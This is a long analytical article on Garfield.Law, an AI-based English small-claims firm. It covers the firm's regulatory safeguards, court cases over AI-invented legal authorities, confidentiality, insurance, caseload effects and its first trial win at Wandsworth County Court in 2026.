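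The High Court then ruled that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the government's legislation website. According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), the court decided against contempt proceedings in both Ayinde and a second case it heard at the same time.

The ban does little harm to most of Garfield's clients, because small debt disputes usually depend on facts such as what the parties agreed and whether the work was any good. A claimant whose case depends on a precedent has to find it herself or pay someone else to. The ban also doesn't put the firm in breach of its duty to the court, because solicitors only have to tell the court about relevant cases they are aware of.

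The SRA did not explain how the software enforces the ban. Instructing an LLM not to cite cases would be a weak method, since LLMs do not always follow instructions. A filter would be stronger, because references to English cases follow a standard pattern that ordinary code can recognise. But it would miss a sentence such as "the courts treat silence as acceptance", which gets the law wrong without naming a case. A debtor who has used a chatbot may also file a defence full of fake cases, which somebody would have to check.

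A bigger gap is that much of the law is in statutes and court rules, and debt claims depend far more on these than on precedents. The barrister in Ayinde also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" councils to house people waiting for a review, when under the Act they only "may".

The High Court's *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith* (2026) concerned a rule that an AI tool had invented. Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm, had applied to move an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement, and the judge asked what power he had to release the outgoing practitioner from liability. A recently qualified solicitor asked an AI tool that the firm was piloting. It answered with a false version of rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules that gave the court that power. The real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply. The solicitor twice asked the tool for the exact wording and got the same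 false text, each time with a warning to verify it, but the firm sent it to the court without doing so.

When the judge pointed out that the words did not exist, the solicitor used the tool again to help draft a second letter, which passed the words off as a summary of several provisions. The judge found this "impossible to accept". SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* (2026) says he might have taken no further action over the original mistake if the firm had explained it clearly and apologised. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* reports that he instead publicly admonished the firm and two supervising solicitors. The firm had already reported itself to the SRA.

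A ban on case law would not have prevented any of this. Garfield's expert system protects it against invented deadlines and procedural steps, but does not cover every sentence of a letter or a reply to a defence. An LLM could still write that a debtor must do something the law doesn't require.

### The client's approval

Garfield needs the client's approval partly because the decision to sue belongs to the client. A plumber with a good claim against a builder may still not want to sue if the builder gives him half his work. Approval also lets the client, who knows the facts best, check them. Young told the American Arbitration Association that his old firm also ran every draft past the client, because lawyers supply the arguments but rely on the client for the facts.

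Approval is a much weaker check on the law. An electrician can see that an invoice total is wrong, but she probably can't tell whether the particulars of claim should name the man who hired her or his company, or whether a polite sentence in a letter concedes part of her case. A solicitor's approval is a better check, but Legal Futures reported that three-fifths of Garfield's users are not lawyers, and many of them presumably chose the service because they could not do this work themselves.

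The user who recovered about £7,000 with one letter spent four minutes on the system, according to Litigating AI. That is long enough to check a letter about a single invoice, but not to test the particulars of a disputed claim.

Approving court documents has legal consequences for the client. Particulars of claim carry a statement of truth, a signed declaration that the facts in them are true, and signing one without honestly believing it can be contempt of court. That risk should make people read more carefully, but even lawyers do not always do so. CMS's *Artificial intelligence in litigation practice post Ayinde and Mazur* describes a case in Birmingham in October 2025 in which fictitious authorities reached the court in a document verified by a statement of truth. An AI feature in a common case-management program had produced them, and the judge made a wasted costs order.

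Garfield remains responsible for legal errors in a draft, such as relying on the wrong legal basis, even if the client clicks to approve the draft. CMS takes Ayinde to mean that a solicitor cannot outsource accuracy to a client. The client is in a weaker position if the mistake is factual, because the firm can reply that she confirmed the facts it showed her.

### Human checking

When Garfield launched in May 2025, Young told Legal IT Insider that he was checking each document before it went out and would move over time to "a risk-based sampling approach". This matched the SRA's statement that oversight would be greater in the initial phase. Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the ‘1st AI-Driven Law Firm’ A Big Deal?* (2025) reported that the SRA's list of solicitors showed only Young at the firm, and predicted that he would be very busy if the service became popular. The Law Gazette thought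 full checking would not be viable in that case. In August, the American Arbitration Association still introduced him as the person who reviewed all the output.

In April 2026, Young told Thomas that a lawyer checked documents created with LLMs before the firm issued them. This seems to leave out documents that the expert system completes from a template, but it is stricter than sampling, which the firm had evidently not yet adopted for anything an LLM had drafted. The number of cases was still manageable. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, reported just over 600 claims in a little more than a year, or about a dozen a week.

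Risk-based sampling normally means reading every document of the kinds most likely to go wrong, and a selection of the rest. It is good at finding faults that recur. If an error in the code spoils one letter in ten, a lawyer who reads 50 letters chosen at random has a 99.5% chance of seeing it. If an LLM makes a serious mistake in one letter in a hundred, the same sample has only about a 40% chance of including one. Even then, the lawyer corrects only that letter, and the other faulty ones are still sent.

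Young doubts that human checking will remain useful. He told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to adjust the system's work, so the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He has a point, because a tired lawyer can replace a correct figure with a wrong one, and every check adds delay and expense to a letter that costs £7.50.

The weak part of the argument is the evidence that lawyers rarely change anything, because this could mean either that the drafts are good or that the lawyers are missing the mistakes. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it "automation bias", and experiments have found it in experienced pilots as well as in students. Reliable systems can make it worse, because someone who has read 200 faultless drafts is unlikely to read the next one closely. Human oversight also fails when reviewers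 lack time or training, according to an analysis by a privacy professionals' association cited in *Security for Legal SaaS*, yuch85's online guide to legal software.

Cork v Smith is a well-documented example of failed review. The partner took the quoted rule at face value and replied within about an hour that the letter looked "good to go". The senior associate then gave it only a cursory look because the partner had already approved it. She had once searched for such a power without success, and assumed that her junior colleague had found something she had missed. Mason points out in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that the firm had the money for proper safeguards and had recently invested in AI training. The letter would have counted in the software's favour by Young's measure, since neither supervisor corrected the false text.

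The case is only partly comparable to Garfield's, because neither supervisor knew that AI had produced the text. They were trusting a colleague, whereas Garfield's lawyers know they are reading AI drafts and see the same few types of document every day. The case is also better evidence against careless checking than against checking in general, because anyone who had looked up the rule would have seen the problem in minutes. Garfield could test Young's view by planting errors in drafts and counting how many its lawyers catch, and by recording how often their changes make a draft worse. It would be rash to stop checking without figures like these.

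### Quality, confidentiality and conflicts

The SRA also sought reassurance that the firm had processes for checking the quality of its work, keeping clients' information confidential and avoiding conflicts of interest. It did not say what these processes were.

Some of the quality checking is automatic. Long told the American Arbitration Association that the system records each user's route through a claim, and that LLMs analyse what users do for signs that something went wrong and send feedback to the team at all hours. This should work well for finding users who get stuck or complain. It is less likely to reveal a mistake that nobody has noticed, because a user who approves a wrong date behaves the same way as one who approves the right date. If the LLM that checks is similar to the one that drafts, it may also misread the same invoice in the same way.

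Confidentiality is a problem for any firm that relies on another company's LLM. Garfield's clients hand over contracts, customers' details and frank accounts of what went wrong on a job. In Munir, an immigration adviser admitted putting emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve the wording and uploading Home Office decision letters to get summaries. The Upper Tribunal said this placed the information "on the internet in the public domain", breached confidentiality and waived legal privilege, which is a client's right not to disclose communications with their lawyer to the other side. It said firms could use "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot for these tasks without those risks. The tribunal issued the decision in November 2025 and, according to the Law Gazette, published it on 19 February 2026.

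Lawyers have criticised the tribunal's terminology. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* notes that the tools it called "open-source" are proprietary services hosted by their owners. A document uploaded to ChatGPT also does not normally appear on a public web page. Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, argues that what happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read the ruling. Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* describes the remarks as the first direct comment on the question by an English court or tribunal. But the case was about professional misconduct and did not require a ruling on privilege, so a later court could take a narrower view.

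The supplier's terms are probably a better guide than the label. Goodwin (2026) explains that business versions of AI tools generally let the customer keep ownership of the data, do not use it to train models for others, and give the customer more control over storage and access. The public version of the same tool may have very different terms. Young's description of Garfield's LLM as "enterprise grade" suggests that the firm has the safer terms. In most small claims, losing privilege would do limited damage, because under the standard directions each side has to produce only the documents it relies on.

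The rule on conflicts stops a firm from acting for both sides of a dispute. Software can quickly check a debtor's name against the client list, but it may miss a trading name or a sister company. A subtler problem arises if an electrician uses Garfield to sue a building company that also uses Garfield to chase its own customers. The disputes are separate, but the firm now holds the invoices that the company's customers haven't paid, which would help the electrician judge whether the company can pay her. Garfield must not let her benefit from them, so the part of the system that assesses debtors should use only public accounts.

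### Who answers and who pays

According to the SRA, named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's output and for "anything that goes wrong". At Garfield this means Young. The rule is meant to stop a firm from blaming its software, and the courts have taken the same position. The High Court noted in Ayinde that, under the SRA's code, a solicitor remains accountable for work that others do on his behalf. The judges in Munir thought it "neither here nor there" whether a trainee or ChatGPT had inserted a false citation. They added that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own.

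Young is accountable, but he might face no penalty at all if a rare error got past sensible checks. A court or the SRA would ask what checks he had set up and how he reacted when something went wrong. The High Court said that negligence alone is not enough for contempt, and its list of relevant factors includes whether the lawyer gave an immediate and truthful explanation. Lund raised a related worry with Thomas that complaints systems may not be able to deal with services delivered by technology alone, where no individual lawyer exercised any judgement. This is not yet a serious problem at Garfield, but it would become one if lawyers stopped reading the drafts.

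A client who wants compensation would normally claim against the company, Garfield.Law Limited, rather than Young. Gatehouse Chambers, a set of barristers, thinks Munir gives an idea of how courts will approach negligence claims over AI. Courts will probably apply the ordinary test of whether the firm took the care a competent solicitor would have taken.

The company is backed by its insurer. The SRA requires licensed bodies to have cover of at least £3 million for any one claim, not including the cost of defending the claim.

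The compulsory terms of the policy matter as much as the amount. The insurer may exclude only what is on the SRA's list, and AI is not on it. Computer failure is, but that exclusion does not apply to a client's claim over bad legal work. The insurer cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the firm misdescribed its technology when it bought the policy. Nor can the firm use its own terms and conditions to reduce its liability below the minimum. If the firm closes and no other practice takes it over, the cover lasts for another six years. A client with a good claim is therefore about as well protected against an LLM's mistake as against a solicitor's.

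Software makes it more likely that one fault will harm many clients. The insurer may treat similar mistakes in "a series of related matters" as a single claim. If faulty code ruined 400 claims worth £10,000 each, the losses would come to £4 million, and the insurer might argue that it owed only £3 million. But it would have trouble showing that debts owed to unconnected businesses were related. Garfield also had only about 600 claims in its first year, many of them presumably for far less than £10,000, so it was well below the limit.

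The insurance does little for alleged debtors. A solicitor normally owes no duty of care to a client's opponent, so someone who pays £500 he never owed has to recover it from the creditor, not from Garfield.

### Monitoring after launch

Most of what is publicly known about the SRA's monitoring comes from Young. He told the American Arbitration Association in August 2025 that the firm had "quarterly check-ins" with the regulator and gave it as much feedback as client confidentiality allowed. Long added that the firm produced reports on how users moved through the system, which he thought the SRA must find unusual. Young saw the meetings partly as a way to help the SRA prepare for the next AI firms.

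Neither founder gave any figures for errors, complaints or corrected documents. The SRA had not said in its announcement what it would measure or how long the closer monitoring would last. Quarterly meetings are a reasonable way to spot trends, but a fault that appeared the day after one meeting could affect claims for three months before the next. Between meetings, the SRA would depend on complaints and on Young's own reports.

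### A wrong date and a wrong sum

Suppose the electrician has an old unpaid invoice for £2,500, due on 5 April 2020. She has six years to sue. In mid-March 2026 she uploads the invoice, which gives the date as 05/04/2020, and an LLM reads this the American way, as 4 May.

The expert system correctly adds six years to the wrong date and calculates a deadline in early May. Garfield sends a letter before action. The customer, a building company, asks for a little more time, and the electrician agrees because she thinks she has several weeks left. Garfield sends the claim to the court on 20 April, about two weeks after the actual deadline, with 4 May 2020 as the due date in the particulars.

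The electrician could have noticed the error each time she approved a document, but few people would spot a one-month difference in a date from six years ago, and she may not know that her claim depends on it. A lawyer should do better, because a debt that old is a warning sign to any litigator. But nothing in the draft itself looks wrong, so he would have to open the invoice, and do so in March. If he first compares the dates when he checks the particulars in late April, it will be too late to save the claim.

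If the firm had moved to sampling, it could have required a lawyer to read every claim whose deadline was less than three months away. That rule would have worked here because even the wrong deadline was close. If the LLM had misread the year as 2022, the deadline would have seemed further away and the rule would not have sent the claim to a lawyer.

The mistake might never matter, because a court does not normally reject a late claim unless the defendant raises the point. If the company ignores the claim, the electrician can still get a default judgment. If the company defends the claim and points out the date, she loses a claim that was good when she came to the firm, and she is out of pocket for the £115 court fee and Garfield's charges.

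Garfield.Law Limited would probably be liable for this, because a competent solicitor would have checked the date. A court would value the lost claim by its chance of success, so if she'd had an 80% chance of winning and collecting the money, it was worth £2,000. The firm could argue that she confirmed the date herself, and the court might reduce her compensation a little for that. She could also complain to the Legal Ombudsman. The insurer might not pay anything at first, since policies usually have an excess, which is the first part of each loss and is paid by the firm. But if Garfield failed to pay the excess within 30 days, she could require the insurer to pay it. Young would have to answer to the SRA for the checks that failed.

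A wrong sum can harm the company being sued. Suppose the company had paid a £500 deposit that the LLM missed, so Garfield claims £2,500 when the debt is only £2,000. The electrician is the best safeguard against this error, because she received the deposit. If she doesn't notice and the company doesn't respond, the court will enter judgment for £500 too much without looking at the invoice. The company can ask the court to set aside or correct the judgment, and the electrician will have to give up the £500, but this leaves her with almost no loss to claim from Garfield. The company, which has lost time and possibly its good credit record, normally has no claim against Garfield, though it can complain to the SRA.

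## Reactions and the first year of work, May 2025 to June 2026

Young expected other lawyers to dislike Garfield. He told The Geek in Review that when the Financial Times broke the story he worried about being "taken behind the proverbial woodshed and shot". Instead he received many friendly messages, and senior judges from other countries asked to talk to him. He was speaking less than two weeks after the news, when people who write to a founder mostly want to congratulate him, but the published comment was largely favourable too. Commentators disagreed about whether Garfield was a new kind of firm, and some worried about what would happen if it grew.

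### Was it a new kind of firm?

The legal technology site Artificial Lawyer thought Garfield less novel than the headlines suggested. Law firms already had lawyers sign off documents drafted with AI. Macfarlanes, a London firm, sold its clients a subscription to document review through Harvey, an AI product for lawyers. Cheap online legal services were not new either. Farewill had become one of Britain's largest providers of wills through online forms, with a lawyer on hand where needed, and the American company DoNotPay was trying to help people with small claims as early as 2018. The British company Contend sold AI legal help without SRA authorisation. The site concluded that Garfield won approval because it was still a law firm, with a lawyer to take the blame. It also called Garfield an important step forward.

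The SRA had already acknowledged in its announcement that many firms used AI, both behind the scenes and in services to the public. It claimed only that Garfield was the first "purely AI-based" firm it had authorised, and none of the site's examples contradicts that.

Corsino San Miguel, a member of an AI research group in the Scottish Government's legal directorate, argued in his article for the Law Society of Scotland that the SRA had authorised a firm for the design of its software rather than the strength of its lawyers. He described Garfield as "built not around lawyers but around law itself". Lund took a similar view in 2026, after the SRA had also licensed LawFairy, telling Thomas that regulators no longer assume that a human lawyer must stand between the client and the law.

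Both men overstate what the SRA did. Its licensing tests are about people, its rules still require an experienced lawyer to supervise the work, and Young says it examined his team very closely.

The way the firm works is a better argument for its novelty. If Macfarlanes lost its AI tools, its lawyers could review the documents themselves and charge more, but Garfield would have nothing to sell at £7.50 without its software. A conventional firm can take on only as many clients as its lawyers have time for, while Garfield is limited mainly by the time its lawyers spend checking. On this view, the firm was still fairly conventional in 2025, when Young read every document, and would become a new kind of firm only when lawyers stopped reading most of them.

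Daniel Lundqvist, a Swedish lawyer and an officer of the International Bar Association's technology committee, was more cautious. He told Thomas that the SRA allows AI-led services only in "narrow, standardised areas of law" and is not endorsing AI as a general replacement for lawyers. The phrase fairly describes the work Garfield and LawFairy do, but Garfield's licence does not limit it to such areas.

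### What solicitors' representatives said

Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, called the authorisation "a significant milestone", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025). He said AI firms could make legal services more affordable, that the profession must make sure safeguards were in place, and that solicitors remained accountable to their clients whatever technology they used.

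In January 2026, New Law Journal's *Existing framework sufficient to regulate AI, says Law Society* (2026) reported that Jeffery's organisation, the Law Society, had advised the government that the legal sector needed no further legislation on AI. Jeffery said the main obstacles were uncertainty, cost, data and skills. This is consistent with his earlier statement, since solicitors are accountable whatever tool they use. But accountability mostly helps clients after something has gone wrong, by giving them someone to complain about. It does not tell them beforehand whether a lawyer will read their claim.

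Dechert, an American law firm, thought the SRA's safeguards were in line with a trend in some American courts, which require lawyers to disclose any use of AI in a filing and certify that they have checked the parts it wrote. Under those rules, a judge learns from each filing whether AI helped to write it, whereas the SRA vetted Garfield once and then left Young to check each document.

San Miguel also asked how new lawyers would learn the job if software did their early tasks. Young answered in The Geek in Review that AI would take away tedious work but make many more cases worth bringing, so lawyers would have as much to do as before. He also told Legal Futures that law firms liked Garfield because they could run more small claims without recruiting staff. Both statements could be true, but the second is discouraging for trainees looking for jobs.

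The effect on existing lawyers probably depends on the kind of firm. Solicitors rarely made a living from one-off claims for £2,000, so Garfield takes little business from them. Firms that recover debts in bulk have more to lose. In *Garfield AI’s first court victory*, its commentary on the 2026 trial, the law firm Foot Anstey expects these firms to face stronger competition and pressure to cut their fees.

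### More claims in slow courts

If Garfield makes it worthwhile to sue over small debts, more people will sue, as Young himself has said. Foot Anstey predicts more claims, more demands before action and greater use of the county court. The service is meant to help creditors such as unpaid plumbers do this, but it will mean more work for courts that are already struggling with their caseload. Rose reports that claimants started 571,250 county court claims between April and June 2026, the most in any quarter since the figures began in 2009. Defendants contested 15% more claims than a year earlier, according to the Law Gazette, but the number of trials fell by 10%.

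Garfield had almost nothing to do with this. Its users started about 600 claims in just over a year, some of which never went beyond a letter, while the county court receives roughly two million a year.

A whole industry of such firms could add noticeably to the courts' work. If they brought 1% more claims, or about 5,700 a quarter, and defendants contested these as often as other claims, the courts would have about 800 more defended cases each quarter and 120 more trials, on top of the present 12,000 trials. They could probably cope with that. A 10% increase in claims would mean about 1,200 more trials a quarter, in courts that are already slow. The burden might be heavier still, because customers probably dispute tradesmen's invoices more often than drivers dispute parking charges.

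There is some evidence from the United States that AI has this effect. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* describes a study of the federal courts, which found that more people had represented themselves since LLMs became available. The increase came mostly from people who were suing. Levy, one of the researchers, said LLMs had "lowered the cost of entry to the courts" and made it easy to file complaints that follow a template. He called the net benefit to society "an open question". Federal courts do not handle ordinary small claims, so the study is a guide to the direction of the effect in England but not its size.

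Weak claims are a bigger worry than a large number of claims. DWF, a law firm that often defends claims for insurers, complains in *AI, litigants in person and the rise of 'legal spam'* (2026) that AI is helping people without lawyers to bring cases that have no merit. It recommends challenging these cases early and, for the worst offenders, asking for a civil restraint order, which stops a person from making further claims or applications without a judge's permission.

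Garfield should produce less of this than a general chatbot because it turns away claims that are too old or too large, and a solicitor is responsible for what it sends to court. Foot Anstey's warning about defective court papers also concerns unregulated tools. But Garfield cannot check whether an electrician did the wiring properly, so it will sometimes help a creditor present a bad claim well.

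### The people being sued

Garfield works only for creditors. Young told Legal Futures that it was good for defendants too, because they would receive properly presented claims in a part of the court system where many people have no lawyer. The Law Gazette described the alternative as a litigant who arrives with carrier bags full of papers.

He is right about a defendant who wants to contest the claim. She can answer a claim that states the contract, the date and the sum much more easily than four pages of grievances. But a clear claim does not help her write a defence or find her evidence. It also does much less for defendants who never reply, and most county court judgments are default judgments against people who did not reply.

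The imbalance is worse when the creditor is the stronger party. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom points out that Americans who defend themselves often face institutions such as banks. Young said in May 2025 that Garfield's users already included "big corporations" as well as sole traders, and both pay the same prices, although the company prefers to tell stories about a freelancer or tradesman pursuing a business that won't pay.

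Suppose a large company pays £7.50 to send a former customer a letter before action over a disputed £300 invoice. The customer might have a good defence and still pay, because she is frightened of court or doesn't want to spend her evenings on the case. To the company, this looks like a successful recovery. She may not know that the small claims rule on costs would protect her from the company's legal bill if she fought and lost.

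The obvious remedy is a similar service for defendants, run by another firm or by Garfield in disputes where it does not act for the creditor. Such a service would be harder to run as a business, because a successful defence doesn't usually bring in money to pay the fee.

### Can one solicitor keep up?

The Law Gazette and Artificial Lawyer both doubted that Young could keep checking everything if the service became popular. He was able to do so in its first year. If each claim produced three documents and each document took ten minutes to check, a dozen claims a week would take him six hours. Ten times as many claims would take 60 hours a week, on top of his work as chief executive. The firm could share the checking among its consultant solicitors, but it would have to pay them out of very small fees.

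Young told The Geek in Review that in the longer term he would concentrate on the riskiest cases, by which he meant the defended ones. These involve the most difficult drafting, but the other side and usually a judge or mediator will also look at the claim. In an undefended case, Garfield's lawyer may be the only person besides the client who could catch a mistake before the court enters judgment. A sensible sampling scheme would therefore include plenty of undefended claims, especially those against individuals.

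### Other countries

Thomas found in April 2026 that no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA in authorising AI firms. Garfield is usually contrasted with DoNotPay, which advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The best-known action against DoNotPay was about its advertising, although Legal IT Insider wrote that American platforms like it had been shut down amid litigation for practising law without a licence.

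The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced a complaint against DoNotPay in September 2024. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC also objected to a claim that the service could find breaches of the law on a small business's website using only the owner's email address. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC approved the final order on 16 January 2025. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and it bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

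The SRA examined Garfield before it opened, whereas the FTC acted against DoNotPay after customers had paid. Garfield also had a lawyer checking its output, which DoNotPay allegedly did not. But the FTC's main complaint was about missing evidence, and Garfield has not published any comparison of its work with a solicitor's either.

American states control who may practise law, and most do not let non-lawyers own law firms. Thomas mentions Utah and Arizona as exceptions that are making room for new kinds of provider, including technology-based ones. Utah opened a supervised trial scheme for new services in 2020, and Arizona has allowed non-lawyers to own firms since 2021. A company like Garfield would have a better chance of being allowed to operate there than in most of the country.

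Garfield could not exist in India in its present form. It has outside investors, and one of its founders is a physicist. Pranav Srivastava, a partner at a New Delhi law firm, told Thomas that India bars non-lawyers from owning law firms and prefers lawyers to lead the adoption of AI. Some Canadian provinces let companies test new legal services under supervision, but Owens (2026), in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, says Canada has licensed no equivalent to Garfield. Owens also counts more than 150 Canadian rulings on fabricated citations and invented legal arguments since early 2024, which give regulators there a reason to be careful.

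Young thinks other countries could copy the idea but would find it difficult. He told The Geek in Review that England had a government keen on AI, receptive judges, a regulator able to license the firm, insurers willing to cover it and a court computer system it could connect to. That computer system was barely adequate. Garfield sends its claims to a bulk processing centre in Northampton, and Young said the staff there would like its technology to be ten years more advanced.

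### The first 600 claims

By June 2026, users had started more than 600 claims on the platform, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. The firm said it had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 for them, and that the claims ranged from about £30 to £10,000.

This works out at about £830 for each claim started, well below the £10,000 limit and in the range where a solicitor's bill could easily exceed the debt. The figure supports the firm's argument that it helps people who would otherwise give up. But it is not the size of a typical claim or the amount a typical user received. If only half of the claims had succeeded, the average successful claim would have been worth about £1,670. A few large debts could also account for much of the total, since one claim for £10,000 adds as much as 333 claims for £30.

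The word "resolved" makes the total harder to interpret. Owens reports that the firm recovered about £500,000, which implies that all the money reached clients. But a claim could also count as resolved if the creditor settled for half the debt, or won a judgment that the debtor has not paid. The firm has not said how much of the total debtors have paid.

It also did not give a success rate, or say how many users abandoned their claims, how many complained, or how often its lawyers corrected a draft. Owens says almost all the claims settled before any hearing, but some must still have been under way. Half of the small claims that reach trial take more than 41 weeks to get there, so most disputes that went to court after the summer of 2025 would not have had a trial by June 2026. The early results therefore probably include too many easy cases, in which the debtor paid after a letter, and some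 of those debtors would have paid anyway.

The firm cannot have earned much from this work. If every user had bought the two letters and the claim documents, 600 claims would have brought in about £36,000 before VAT. If each had paid £400, the approximate charge in the 2026 trial, they would have brought in £240,000, but very few claims went that far, so the true figure was probably much closer to £36,000. That would not pay a core team of five for long, so the firm must have relied on its angel investors (wealthy individuals backing young companies) or on other income, such as fees from law firms. Stanford Law School's *Garfield AI*, an entry in its index of legal technology companies, gave no funding total in June 2026. It listed the firm's revenue model as subscription, although users pay for each step.

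Young told Legal Futures in May 2025 that the system was modular, so he could add other types of small claim. The next might be tenants' claims over disrepair in their homes. He also expected to do some work for consumers, and thought Garfield could eventually have a role in the fast track, the next level up from small claims. He did not want to go much further, because larger cases have more parties and quickly become complicated, and he thought people would want human lawyers for them.

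A year later, Legal Futures still described the service as helping businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The main addition was a junior barrister, whom Garfield instructed for a freelance consultant whose client had refused to pay her £7,000.

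## The trial at Wandsworth County Court, May to June 2026

The consultant, Tamires Camal Taquidir, had done human resources (HR) work for a hospitality business that press reports do not name. Most reports put her unpaid fees at £7,000, but The Lawyer Portal says the fees were about £5,000 and the rest was interest. If so, the debt probably dated from around 2023, since £5,000 would take about three years to earn £2,000 in interest at the statutory rate for late business payments.

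The business hired solicitors, disputed the debt and made a counterclaim, its own claim against Taquidir in the same case. The Lawyer Portal puts the counterclaim at £1,500. If the judge had upheld both claims in full, she would have been left with £5,500. She said the counterclaim "was intended to intimidate me", according to Computer Weekly. The reports do not explain what the business accused her of, so readers cannot tell whether she was right.

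Her barrister, Dominic Li, said the case depended on whether there was an oral agreement and what its terms were. English law enforces most spoken contracts as it does written ones, but they are harder to prove. Without a signed document, the judge has to decide whose account to believe, using any invoices and messages. An LLM can find the price in a written contract, but it can't establish what two people said to each other. This made the case more difficult than a typical unpaid invoice.

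### Fourteen months at most

Garfield could not lawfully have issued the claim before it got its licence on 14 March 2025, fourteen months before the hearing. If the case took the average of about 48 weeks to reach trial, Taquidir started it in about June 2025 and was among the firm's earliest users. The two sides had presumably failed to settle at the compulsory mediation.

The hearing took place on 14 May 2026 at Wandsworth County Court, in south-west London, and lasted three hours. Both sides had barristers. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* describes several witnesses and extensive cross-examination, so the hearing was much closer to a conventional trial than the small claims rules require. The judge reserved judgment. She later awarded Taquidir the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim.

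Garfield publicised the win on 22 June, and several publications mistook this for the date of the trial or the judgment. The Lawyer Portal says Li appeared in court that day. Owens writes that Garfield won "last month" and then refers to "the June 22 trial". *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?*, an article in HRD, a magazine for HR managers, says the court handed down the result on 22 June. That is unlikely, because the Law Gazette reported in June that the award had come "earlier this month". The exact date of the judgment is not public.

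### Software, solicitor and barrister

Young told Legal Futures that Taquidir used Garfield for all the legal work before the trial. The system produced the letter before action, the particulars of claim, a response to the defence and counterclaim, the directions questionnaire, four witness statements and the trial bundle. The defendant had a conventional law firm at every stage, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*.

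Taquidir decided not to argue the case herself. Young then got the names of some junior barristers from the clerks at One Essex Court, a leading set of commercial barristers he knew from his years as a City litigator. Taquidir chose Li, and Garfield instructed him shortly before the trial. Few people with a £7,000 claim have a solicitor with such contacts, and Garfield's later users may not get the same help.

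Li cross-examined the other side's witnesses and made the closing submissions. The Lawyer Portal reports that Garfield's documents gave him a solid foundation for both. Garfield can write a skeleton argument, but the published lists of those documents do not include one, so Li may have written his own.

He told Legal Cheek that the software's documents were "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial", and he called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". Good cross-examination can decide a dispute about a conversation, but without the judgment nobody outside the courtroom can tell how much it affected this result.

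The witness statements probably mattered a lot too, since they would have set out most of Taquidir's evidence. Proposed court rules now address AI-drafted statements. Cross-examination is a good way to test whether an LLM has overstated what a witness remembers, because a witness who doesn't remember what is in her statement will struggle to defend it. The business had a barrister to ask the questions and Taquidir still won, which is some evidence that the statements were sound, and better evidence than a demonstration could provide.

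### Did a lawyer check the documents?

Legal Cheek began its report by saying that Garfield had won "without a single lawyer handling the pre-trial work". Owens wrote that the system had prepared every document "without any human lawyer involvement". Robbie (2026) went further in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, an article for Australian lawyers, and said that no lawyer had overseen the work.

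The claim that no lawyer was involved is wrong, if only because Young found the barristers. It may be true that no lawyer drafted anything, but the claim that no lawyer oversaw the work contradicts what the firm had said about its practice.

In April 2026, two months before the publicity, Young said that a lawyer checked documents created with LLMs before the firm issued them. The standard directions would have required Taquidir to file her witness statements by 30 April, so he said this at about the time the firm was finishing her case. The letter before action and the claim probably dated from the first half of 2025, when Young said he was checking every document himself.

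In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, Young said that after a claim was issued, checking took longest if the debtor defended it. Taquidir's case had a defence, a counterclaim and solicitors on the other side. Wooff (2026), in *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm*, published a month after the announcement, describes Young as "the oversight layer", who reviews AI-generated content and deals with anything exceptional. Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* also describes Garfield's model as including human legal oversight.

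A lawyer, most likely Young, almost certainly read the main documents before Garfield sent them out. Otherwise, the firm would have dropped one of the safeguards the SRA relied on, in one of its hardest cases to date.

The firm has not said who checked the documents in this case, how long it took or what changed as a result, so the win is weak evidence about the software. The system did very well if Young read the four statements and changed almost nothing, but if he rewrote half of them, Taquidir won with the help of an experienced litigator who started from a machine's draft. The time spent checking also affects the economics of the service. Five hours of work by a solicitor of Young's experience would be worth well over £1,000, and the firm reportedly charged her about £400 for everything.

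### What £400 paid for

Reports differ on what the £400 covered. Computer Weekly calls it "Garfield AI fees". According to Solicitor News, Garfield said Taquidir spent that amount pursuing the case, and HRD calls it her total legal bill. The Lawyer Portal says she paid about £400 "plus disbursements", which are payments a law firm makes to others on a client's behalf, such as court and barristers' fees.

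The Lawyer Portal must be right about the court fees, because the official fees for a claim of this size come to £801, twice what she reportedly spent. People on low incomes can apply for a reduction, but no report suggests that she did.

| Item | Amount | Included in the £400? |
|---|---|---|
| Garfield's charges | About £400 | Yes |
| Court fee to issue the claim | £455 | No |
| Court fee for the hearing | £346 | No |
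| Barrister's fee | Not published | Probably not |

Not counting the barrister, the case therefore cost about £1,200, or 17% of the sum she claimed. If the £400 excluded VAT, she paid another £80.

Li's fee is less clear. One Legal Cheek reader remarked that £400 would be a very low fee for the barrister alone, and another suggested that either Garfield had paid him itself or he had worked for very little. Both are possible, since the firm had a good reason to want a barrister at its first trial, and Young told Legal Futures that three hours in front of a judge was "incredibly useful" experience for a junior. But the simplest explanation is that Li's fee was one of the disbursements, charged on top of the £400. If he charged £500, for example, Taquidir would have spent £900 on lawyers and legal software, more than double the reported figure. If the business pays in full, including court fees,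 she should keep about £6,600, less Li's fee.

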